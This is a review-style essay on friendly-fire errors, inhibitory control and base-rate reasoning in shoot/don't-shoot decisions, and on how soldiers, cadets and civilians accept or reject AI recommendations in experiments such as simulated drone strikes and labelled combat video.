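Avoiding the second failure takes a separate skill. Biggs and Pettijohn, in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, gave Navy personnel several tests of how well they could hold back a response, then a video simulation in which they had to shoot attackers and spare non-combatants. Tactical Science's *Shooting the Wrong Person*, a newsletter's summary of the study, reports that among the 62 participants, those who were better at cancelling a response shot fewer non-combatants, even after the researchers allowed for marksmanship. Faster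 responders hit more attackers. Both links were modest. Being one standard deviation better at cancelling a response went with about 0.3 standard deviations fewer non-combatants shot, and being one standard deviation faster went with about 0.24 standard deviations more attackers hit. Training soldiers to fire faster might therefore not teach them to hold fire.

### The go/no-go task

Psychologists study the ability to hold back a response with the go/no-go task, in which a person responds to one kind of signal but not another. In a widely used version, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, digits flash up about once a second and the person presses a key for every digit except 3. Pressing at a 3 corresponds to shooting a friend. If the digits run from 1 to 9, 89% of them call for a press.

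*The Effects of Load Carriage and Physical Fatigue on Cognitive Performance* describes a more military version of the task. Participants walk with a load and press a button on their weapon when they hear an AK-47, but not when they hear the American M4. In one block, they know they will hear only AK-47s, so the difference in speed between blocks shows how much being ready to stop slows them down.

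After a run of go signals, pressing becomes the default, and the person has to actively suppress it. His hand may already be moving by the time he has identified the 3. Frequent go signals also encourage haste, because someone who presses as soon as anything appears will be right nine times in ten. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016), in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, tested 30 people with go signals making up 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of all signals. People responded faster as go signals became more common. A rival theory, that the errors come from mind-wandering, less easily explains this increase in speed.

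### Simulated friendly fire

In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) replaced the task's digits with people. In their first experiment, New Zealand students with infrared guns searched nine zones on one floor of a building. A research assistant stood in each zone as either a friend or an enemy, and only the enemies wore hats. Both pointed a gun at the student and fired after about a second.

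In the second experiment, each student stood still while an assistant stepped into a doorway 5.8 metres away 180 times, for about 1.5 seconds each time. The assistant wore a cap facing forwards to signal a friend or backwards to signal an enemy. The same students also did the digit task, pulling a trigger instead of pressing a key.

| Task | Share of enemies (or go signals) | Friends shot | Enemies not shot |
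|---|---|---|---|
| Searching rooms, 7 students | 11% | 3.6% | 0% |
| | 50% | 4.8% | 0% |
| | 89% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Doorway, 13 students | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| Digits on a screen, same 13 students | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| | 89% | 55.4% | 0.4% |

The difference in the doorway task, 31.5 percentage points, has a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 42 points, so the effect is large even though few students took part. The figure of 23.5% is much less certain because each student met only four friends in that condition, for a total of about 28 encounters. The danger seems to rise steeply somewhere between 50% and 89% enemies, but a sample of seven students is too small to show where.

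Students who fired faster in the doorway task also shot more friends (r = −0.64). If the group averages are treated as one observer's, sensitivity (d′) was about 4.5 and the criterion 0 when enemies were rare, compared with about 3.0 and −1.0 when they were common. These values are rough because several of the rates are close to 0% or 100%. The criterion moved towards firing, as it should when nearly everyone is an enemy. The drop in sensitivity is more surprising, because the cap was just as easy to see. Some students probably began to fire before they had registered which way it faced. A slower pace might prevent such errors, but clearer markings on friendly troops would do little.

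The students had little or no experience with firearms and were in no danger. Soldiers also make many errors of this kind. *Examining cognition in action* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that enrolled 356 US Army soldiers, mostly infantry. The soldiers aimed replica rifles at life-size images that appeared for one second each, 25 of armed people and five of unarmed people. They fired at the unarmed people 29% of the time in the first study and 22% in the second. Neither study included a comparison drill with few armed people, so the results do not show that the high proportion of armed people caused the errors.

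Soldiers who did better on the digit task held their fire slightly more often, with a pooled correlation of 0.18. That accounts for only about 3% of the variation between soldiers, which is too little to justify using the task to decide who should carry a weapon. But each soldier saw only five unarmed images, which makes the score unreliable, so the true correlation may be stronger.

Distraction does not always make people fire too readily. *Real life does not always get in the way* (Edgar, 2020) contrasts two experiments that used the same verbal memory task as a distraction. In Head and Helton's experiment, the distraction increased wrong presses on the go/no-go task. In Munnik and colleagues' experiment, it left friendly fire unchanged but made people worse at shooting the correct targets.

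### Training people to stop

The stop-signal task measures how quickly a person can cancel a response. He starts to respond to a go signal, and on some trials a stop signal follows after a short delay. The computer lengthens the delay by 50 milliseconds each time he stops and shortens it by the same amount each time he fails, until he fails about half the time. If he normally responds after 450 milliseconds and the delay settles at 250 milliseconds, stopping takes about 200 milliseconds, the difference between the two.

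*Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) tested whether practice at withholding a response would lead people to shoot fewer civilians in a shooting game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, 88 people took part. They played the game for two hours before and after training, which took an hour a day for three days. One group practised go/no-go and stop-signal tasks, while a control group practised searching for objects on a screen.

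After training, the group that practised stopping shot fewer civilians, and the control group did not change. The people with the most symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) improved most. Neuroscience News' *Avoiding Civilian Casualties With Help of Brain Training* reports that the trained group also hit more of the right targets, so they had not simply become reluctant to fire. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity improved. But people who have spent three hours learning to hold back may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and the control group's practice at visual search would not create the same expectation.

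In the master's thesis *Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors*, Rovers (2019) points out that Biggs, Cain and Mitroff did not measure stopping speed before and after training, so they could not show that participants shot fewer civilians because they stopped faster. Rovers had 44 students practise either the stop-signal task or the go/no-go task at home for 22 minutes a day over six days. Both groups became faster at stopping and more accurate at shooting, with no reliable difference between them. Either both exercises work, or the students improved because they had played the shooting game before. The study had no untrained group, which would have distinguished these explanations. The go/no-go group also had only 13 members, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the exercises.

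*Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) reported a benefit among trained police officers who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons, which makes the effect more plausible for professionals. But Biggs co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent replication. An armed force would also need to know how long the benefit lasts, which the 2015 team had yet to establish, according to Duke Today (2015).

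### An opponent who shoots back

The threat of being hit changes how readily people fire. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, showed 36 police officers life-size videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either drew a gun and fired or surrendered with empty hands. In one condition, a cannon shot small plastic projectiles at the officers' legs when the suspect fired, hitting each officer five to seven times. In the other, the officers knew the cannon was off.

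Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias* reports that officers shot about 12% of surrendering suspects when the cannon was off and about 18% when it was on. With the cannon on, they also responded slightly faster to armed suspects, in 467 milliseconds instead of 493. Mistaken shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct ones, which suggests that officers fired before they could see whether the suspect had a gun. Among the twenty officers who wore eye trackers, threat made almost no difference to where they looked or for how long.

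The researchers concluded that threat biased officers towards shooting, meaning that it moved their criterion. If only the criterion had moved, officers would also have shot more of the armed suspects, but the expected increase is small. If they had shot 95% of armed suspects with the cannon off, the same shift would have raised this to about 97%. A slight loss of sensitivity could easily cancel out that increase, and officers who fire before seeing the hands are likely to lose some sensitivity. Threat therefore probably affected the criterion most, but the experiment does not rule out a smaller effect on sensitivity.

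Milder threats have had less consistent effects. Rovers describes an experiment by van Peer and colleagues in which a loud noise followed each mistake. The noise made people act faster and made them worse at stopping, but it didn't make them less accurate. In Rovers' own experiment, students stopped equally fast whether the noise was loud or quiet. Hope (2016), in *Effects of stress and fatigue on police officer response and recall*, cites other experiments in which threat made police shoot sooner and less accurately, but Nieuwenhuys led those too.

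Stress probably shifts soldiers' decisions in the same direction, because they have the same reason to fire first. Long service does not protect against the effect, since the 36 officers had served for 15 years on average. The size of the shift may differ in soldiers, because plastic projectiles are far less frightening than bullets and the officers were less anxious by temperament than most people. Police officers also usually face one suspect whom they hope to arrest, whereas a soldier may have been firing at enemies for an hour when a civilian appears, so the habit of firing adds to the fear. The cannon experiment tested only the effect of fear, and the New Zealand experiments mainly tested the effect of habit.

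Practice under threat may help. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who could fire back with soap cartridges. Before training, the threat made their shots less accurate, but after training under threat it no longer did. This improvement was in marksmanship, so it doesn't show that the training helps officers decide whom to shoot.

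In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) measured how trainees on a military close-combat course chose their targets. The trainees fired painful training rounds at each other at close range, and each was hit about 69 times. Before and after the course, they cleared a building containing an armed attacker and two unarmed people, one aggressive and one passive. They were less likely to fire on an unarmed person after the course, but practice at the test could explain the improvement. Straight after the exchange of fire, which lasted 28 minutes, their estimates of its length were 13 minutes too low, and their estimates of how often they had been hit were 43 too low. An inquiry should therefore be cautious about a soldier's own estimate of how long he had to decide.

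### Expecting an enemy

Prior information can shift the criterion before anyone comes into view. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, that had been in a firefight in the Afghan mountains for 20 hours. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners may already have expected the enemy to approach, in which case their reports were no more independent than those on the Vincennes.

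Clothing is a legitimate cue when armies wear uniforms, but a poor one when fighters dress as civilians. *The MMRMA Deadly Force Project* (Aveni, 2008), a report on simulated police shootings, found that suspects' clothing, age, gender and ethnicity were related to whether officers shot them. The officers' own age and experience made little difference.

Results on ethnicity depend partly on the method. In many experiments, people press "shoot" or "don't shoot" buttons in response to pictures of armed and unarmed men. James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, argued that such experiments reveal little about behaviour in the field. In their more realistic simulator, officers were more hesitant to shoot Black suspects than white ones. The University of Colorado Boulder (2021) describes an experiment in which practice reduced students' racial bias in a shooting task, but a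 demanding mental task eliminated the improvement. A soldier who has unlearned a bias in a quiet room may therefore show it again while following a radio conversation. Which groups a soldier abroad will misjudge depends on whom he has learned to fear, so these American studies can't predict it.

### The base-rate calculation

Even a very good identifier will mostly mark the wrong people if enemies are rare enough. Suppose 1,000 people pass a checkpoint and 20 of them are enemies. An identifier with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% marks 19 of the 20 enemies. It also marks 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. So 19 of the 68 people it marks, or 28%, are enemies.

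In general, if p is the share of enemies, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of marked people who are enemies = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

The table applies the same identifier to different crowds.

| Enemies among 1,000 people | Enemies marked | Others marked | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
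| 2 | About 2 | About 50 | 4% |

The formula does not depend on how the identifier works, so it applies equally to a sentry, a drone operator and software that labels people on a weapon's display. A developer who tests software on equal numbers of enemies and civilians can truthfully report that 95% of the people it marks as enemies are enemies. In a town where one person in 50 is an enemy, most of the people the same software marks as enemies will be civilians.

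The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 2% for half the people marked at the checkpoint to be enemies. A stricter criterion can achieve this. If both kinds of error matter equally, the best criterion for this identifier is about 1.2, at which it would mark about 14 of the 20 enemies and only two other people.

False intelligence can undo this caution. If a report wrongly claims that half the people at the checkpoint are enemies, an observer who believes it should, by the same reasoning, move the criterion back to 0. The observer will then mark 49 harmless people instead of two.

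## Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

A software recommendation can shift a person's judgement in the same way as an intelligence report. Whether the person should follow it depends on how likely the person and the machine each are to be right, and on how much time and effort it would take to check.

Suppose a reviewer and a machine each say whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The reviewer is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, then

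chance that the machine is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

With p = 0.70 and q = 0.90 this comes to 79%, so the reviewer should switch. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.90 it comes to 32%, so he should keep his answer. He should side with whichever is more likely to be right about the case at hand. In practice, the reviewer knows neither p nor q. He has only his own confidence and a belief about the machine's accuracy, which may come from training, a manufacturer's claim or the machine's last few answers.

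We can use the same numbers to estimate when a second look is worth the time. If the first reviewer and the machine agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 4.5%. If they disagree and he switches to the machine's answer, the chance of error is about 21%. Suppose a second look would catch half of the errors. After an agreement, it is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is at least 44 times the harm from taking a second look, but after a disagreement about 10 times is enough. It is therefore reasonable to check less when the machine agrees. But a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may never form his own view, so he can't notice that the two differ.

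Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is known to be better than one's own judgement. A single mistake is weak evidence of either. Someone who follows a machine that is right 90% of the time will sometimes be wrong, though following it may still have been the best policy. Calibrated reliance means following a machine as often as its accuracy in the situation warrants. Kahn and colleagues add that if staff trust software too much because they are following standing procedures, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology.

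### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists call acting on wrong advice an error of commission. An example is approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as overlooking a real launcher that the software did not mark.

Relying on the absence of a flag is partly justified. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, the software flagged 90 of the 100 targets and 180 of the 900 non-targets. An unflagged object therefore has only a 1.4% chance of being a target (10 in 730), compared with 10% for an object chosen at random. An observer who knows this should require more evidence before calling an unflagged object a target. Bias is any reliance beyond that, such as ignoring unflagged objects altogether.

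Errors of omission are harder to study than errors of commission, which an experimenter can measure by giving people a wrong recommendation and seeing whether they follow it. Measuring errors of omission requires showing people a scene in which the software misses something, then comparing how often they miss it with how often people without the software do. Kahn and colleagues could not do this at West Point, because cadets who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An armed force may therefore investigate a wrong strike closely but learn little about a launcher that nobody reported.

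### Stating how reliable an aid is

Before the current interest in AI, researchers studied combat identification aids, devices that help soldiers tell friends from enemies. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment in which 12 soldiers had to decide quickly whether to engage targets that could be friendly or enemy. It tested how the aid's reliability and the soldiers' ability to see affected their decisions. It makes sense to study the two together because a soldier who can barely see the target has less reason to trust his own eyes over the aid.

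People's willingness to follow an aid also depends on what they hear about it. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 people look for targets with help from an imperfect aid. They varied whether the aid was an expert or a novice and how confident it was in its advice. Participants were more willing to comply when the aid was an expert and highly confident.

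However, a single reliability figure can mislead. Many combat identification devices send out a coded query, which a friendly soldier's equipment answers. An answer is strong evidence of a friend, but silence could mean either an enemy or a friend with broken equipment. Suppose enemies never answer and the equipment fails for 10% of friends. If a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, all 50 enemies and five of the friends will be silent, so 9% of the silent people are friends. If he meets 90 friends and 10 enemies, all 10 enemies and nine of the friends will be silent, so 47% are friends. The device is right more than 90% of the time in both cases, but in the second a soldier who fires at everyone who doesn't answer will kill almost as many friends as enemies. He needs to know how often silence means an enemy in his current situation.

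### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people advice that contained no information. Participants played drone operators over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed with them at half of the destinations and disagreed at the other half, regardless of whether they were right. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

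| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The researchers summarise the loss in accuracy as about 20%. The loss was 18 to 24 percentage points, counting only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so the loss over all rounds was about 9 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

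Judging from the figures for the first experiment, participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of which answers were weak, but not enough to make up for the worthless advice. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% and 62%, which conflicts with the researchers' finding that people held on to correct answers more firmly. The percentages would be consistent with that finding if first answers happened to be more accurate than average in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

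Switching would have improved participants' accuracy only if the robot had been right more often than they were. In the second experiment, participants apparently believed it was, since they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching made sense given that belief, but the belief was mistaken. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed half the time. But even an excellent robot would have disagreed fairly often. A robot that was right 90% of the time would agree with a participant who was right 72% of the time in about eight rounds out of 12. Few people would notice the difference between that and the six rounds in which this robot agreed.

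When the robot disagreed, participants who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points, although the agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. A machine's agreement can therefore make a reviewer more confident in a wrong decision.

The robot had this influence even when it did not look human. A life-size robot in the room was also no more persuasive than one on a screen. In the second experiment, participants changed their answer 67.9% of the time when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

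There was no human adviser for comparison, so these results do not show that people trust machines more than they trust other people. The researchers also say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The task tested memory, and participants could no longer look at the evidence by the time the robot spoke.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared their 236 cadets with 702 civilians from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries by Horowitz and Kahn (2024). They chose civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the aircraft task described earlier, with recommendations that were right or wrong at random. The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed all three features needed for a correct answer.

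| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Modelled rate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The published rates of automation bias, 3.9% and 9.0%, appear to be shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. About half of the recommendations were wrong, so wrong advice misled people at roughly twice the published rates. This matches the researchers' statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice. The 8.3% figure (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) is more relevant to an armed force that wants to know how often its reviewers would approve a bad recommendation.

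The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and 229 of those (89%) were counted as algorithm aversion. That rate is hard to believe, since most cadets could identify the aircraft and would have given the correct answer before the advice arrived. The researchers probably defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

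The true rate depends on how often first answers were correct in these rounds, which Kahn and colleagues do not report. If cadets did as well as in practice (77% correct), they disagreed with correct advice about 59 times. They switched 29 times, so they rejected it about half the time. If civilians also did as well as in practice (52%), they rejected it about 80% of the time. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. Even so, the similar published figures, 44.4% and 45.1%, are not evidence that the two groups were equally averse. Cadets may have been much more willing than civilians to accept a correction.

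The same gap in the data affects the rates for wrong advice, because someone whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to a wrong answer. Based on the practice scores again, I estimate that wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'. That would mean civilians followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. This is odd, so their practice score is probably a poor guide to how they did later.

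Military education is one possible reason for the cadets' advantage, but the groups differed in other ways. Cadets were much better at the task, so they needed advice less. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five practice rounds is too crude to remove the whole effect of skill. After adjustment, the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of a civilian's. The civilians also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task, identifying an aircraft, requires no knowledge of technology and so has not changed. That is true, but three years of news about AI and experience with it could have changed what people expected from an "AI algorithm". Kahn and colleagues also say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Giving the training to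 a random half of the cadets before the test would provide much better evidence.

Cadets did respond to what they heard about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference among the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But the adviser was wrong just as often under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing and would presumably have trusted a manufacturer's false claim just as readily.

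Rarely changing one's answer was also a good policy in this experiment, because the advice was no better than chance. The paper reports overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians in its text, but 14% and 23% in its tables. In both versions, cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians. The same reluctance would be a mistake with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Some of what looks like algorithm aversion may be a general reluctance to take advice, since cadets switched about equally often for an AI and a human analyst. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people screening X-rays simultaneous advice from a machine and from what they believed was another person, and people often disregarded both.

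### Australian cadets and labelled video

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The same research group ran the Australian study of software labels mentioned earlier. In August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could click the mouse to shoot. They were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. A stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and walked past with a gun or a phone in the other. The labels on these objects were correct, incorrect or absent.

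The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that both optimists and pessimists about such software may be wrong to assume that people will pay attention to it. The next table shows which effects the experiment could have missed. It gives the odds of a right decision with correct labels divided by the odds with incorrect labels. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value of 2 means the odds were twice as high with correct labels.

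| Scene | Estimated ratio of odds | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin, higher resolution | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| Cabin, lower resolution | 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Passer-by, higher resolution | 2.1 | 0.6 to 7.8 |
| Passer-by, lower resolution | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

These ranges come from the published standard errors and assume that the three kinds of clip were equally common. All four include 1, so the data are compatible with labels having no effect, but also with labels doubling the odds of a right decision or cutting them by almost half. The experiment was too small to support the claim that labels make no difference.

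If the researchers used the standard logistic model, their estimates imply that cadets who saw the cabin scene at higher resolution decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera, which means they usually shot him even then. The briefing had described the area as hostile, which may have made them more willing to shoot.

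Cadets made so many mistakes about the camera that correct labels could have prevented many of them. Taking the estimates at face value, about 27% of decisions about the camera were right when the labels were incorrect. With correct labels, the share could plausibly have been from 17% to 46%. At the upper end, the software would have spared about one person in five, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect that effect. Cadets got about 95% of the passer-by clips right at higher resolution, so the labels had few errors to prevent there.

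Dobos and colleagues think that cadets relied on their own eyes because that felt more natural. Cadets may have felt sure of what they saw, but in the camera clips their confidence would have been misplaced. The researchers had also told them that the labels could be inaccurate or misleading. The labels only named objects, so a cadet who believed the word "camera" still had to judge whether the person meant harm.

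### Why the results differ

Most people changed their minds in response to the robot, but few did in response to the AI at West Point, and the Australian labels had no detectable effect. No experiment has separately tested every difference between these studies, so any explanation is provisional. A civilian experiment with a medical theme helps rule out some simple explanations.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. Some participants also saw a label from an AI, "positive" or "negative", above each image. The labels were always right except on images in which 60% of the cells were one colour, where they were always wrong. Unaided participants misclassified about 6% of those images. The wrong labels raised the error rate to about 20% in the first experiment,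 with 169 students, and to more than 35% in two later experiments with online participants.

| | Evidence at the time of the decision | Who answered first | What people knew about the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Gone, only a memory | The person | The robot said it could be wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | All three features shown, for a limited time | The person | Extensively tested, or still being tested |
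| Dobos and colleagues | On screen | Labels appeared with the video | Labels could be wrong |
| Vicente and Matute | On screen | The label appeared with the image | Mostly right, as they could see for themselves |

Having the evidence in view probably protects people from wrong advice, because they can check it. This may be the main reason Holbrook and colleagues found so much more switching than Kahn and colleagues did. But in Vicente and Matute's task, the wrong label still misled many people, even though anyone could see which colour was more common. Reading a label takes less effort than judging 2,500 cells, so some participants probably stopped looking closely. Time pressure would presumably make this more likely.

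General warnings have limited value too. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but people still followed it. The Australian warning may have worked better because cadets still had the video to rely on. People warned that a machine is sometimes wrong learn that they should be careful, but not which cases to doubt. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet the group as a whole still followed many of those mistakes.

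People are more open to advice when they realise a task is difficult. Holbrook's participants felt unsure and often deferred to the machine. The Australian cadets made many mistakes about the camera, but someone who is sure he has seen a rifle has no reason to consult a label. Oversight can therefore fail when an unsure reviewer adopts the machine's error or when a confident one ignores its correction.

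Whether people answer before or after the machine probably matters too. Holbrook's and Kahn's participants had to give their own answer before they heard the advice, which gives people something to defend and makes any disagreement obvious. People who see labels on the screen from the start may never find out what they would have thought without them. Maven puts its boxes on the video before the analyst has judged it, so in this respect it is closer to the labelled images than to the West Point test. The West Point figures may therefore understate how often analysts would follow such a system's mistakes.

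People are more likely to accept a machine's errors when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the opening rounds. In both later experiments, participants then made more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, which suggests that they checked less as they got used to the labels. The advice at West Point was right only half the time, so its record could not have led cadets to trust it in this way even if they had learned the results.

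Practising first without the AI did not protect participants from its mistakes. In the third experiment, participants who started unaided misclassified 7% of the difficult images, then 37% once they had the AI's help. Those who started with the AI learned a wrong rule from it and kept making its mistakes after the researchers switched it off, with an error rate of 33%. Reviewers who have learned a program's mistakes may therefore repeat them even when they work alone. An armed force that uses human reviewers as an independent check on software should be careful about training them on that software's output without telling them which answers were wrong.

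### Stated trust and actual reliance

Surveys of military personnel mostly measure what people say about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite Lushenko and Sparrow's (2024) study of US cadets' attitudes and Lushenko's (2025) conjoint experiment in the US military. They conclude from this work that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. Lushenko's experiment, like any conjoint experiment, measured stated preferences, so it doesn't show whether people would catch a wrong recommendation.

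Slightly more of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. The cadets' caution fits their lower rate of following wrong advice. But once the researchers controlled for group, trust in AI did not predict whether a person would follow a wrong recommendation.

Other experiments did find a link. People who rated Holbrook's robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often, and in Vicente and Matute's first two experiments, people who repeated more of the AI's errors also trusted AI in healthcare more. Their third experiment showed no such link. All these ratings came after the task, so people may have rated the machine highly because they had just followed it. An armed force that selected reviewers by questionnaire could not be confident that the sceptics would reject more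 bad advice.

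## What people and machines achieve together, and what pressure does to it

To find out whether a person and a machine judge better together than either would alone, researchers compare the pair's results with those of each working alone and with the best result the two could achieve. Counting how often people follow good and bad advice does not show this.

### The ideal combination

Signal detection theory gives this best result. Suppose a person and a machine examine the same object. Each forms some amount of evidence for "target", X₁ and X₂, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. Their sensitivities are d₁ and d₂. The best way to combine the evidence is to weight each judge by sensitivity:

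Z = d₁X₁ + d₂X₂

On average, Z is higher for targets than for non-targets by d₁² + d₂². If the two judges' errors are independent, the standard deviation of Z is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing one by the other gives

d′ of the pair = √(d₁² + d₂²)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2.0 can therefore reach 2.5 together. If half the objects are targets and the midpoint is the criterion in each case, the person alone is right 77% of the time, the machine alone 84% and the pair 89%.

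*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments at an Australian university, 113 people judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. An aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3) gave its answer before each image appeared. Unlike most operators in the field, participants knew how reliable the aid was, could look for as long as they liked and learned after every image whether they had been right.

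In the first experiment, the aid raised the hit rate from 82% to 90% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 14% to 10%. But a participant who always copied the aid would have scored about 93% and 7%. Across all three experiments, the aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.54, which left people 1.00 below the ideal and 0.29 below the better of the person or the aid alone.

The table compares their performance with several rules for combining two judgements. The middle column applies each rule to the example of 1.5 and 2.0, and the right column gives the experimental results.

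| Rule | d′ of the pair in the example | How far aided people fell below the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weight both pieces of evidence by sensitivity | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Weight them equally | 2.47 | 0.92 |
| Hear only the machine's yes or no, and shift one's own criterion by the best amount | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| Say "target" if either judge does | 2.19 | 0.46 |
| Always follow the better judge | 2.00 | 0.29 |
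| In a disagreement, follow the machine as often as it is usually right | 1.91 | 0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 1.74 | They did better, by 0.27 |

Participants moved their criterion only about half as far towards the aid's answer as they should have. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. People did no better with this number than without it, so they probably ignored it. Awarding points for correct answers made little difference either.

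These participants gave too little weight to a good aid, whereas Holbrook's drone operators gave too much weight to a useless one. Both results would make sense if people tend to give advice moderate weight regardless of its quality.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people used an aid inefficiently when screening luggage, as they did with coloured dots. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and the two better ones improved people's discrimination. A 60% aid has a d′ of about 0.5, so even ideal use would raise a person's d′ from 2.0 to only 2.06.

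### Shared errors

The ideal of 2.5 assumes that the person and the machine make independent errors, but haze over a target, for example, can mislead both of them. If r is the correlation between the chance variation in their evidence, the best they can achieve is

d′ of the pair = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)]

In the example, the ceiling falls from 2.50 to 2.25 when r is 0.25, and to 2.08 when r is 0.5. When r is 0.75 it is 2.00, and the person adds nothing to the machine.

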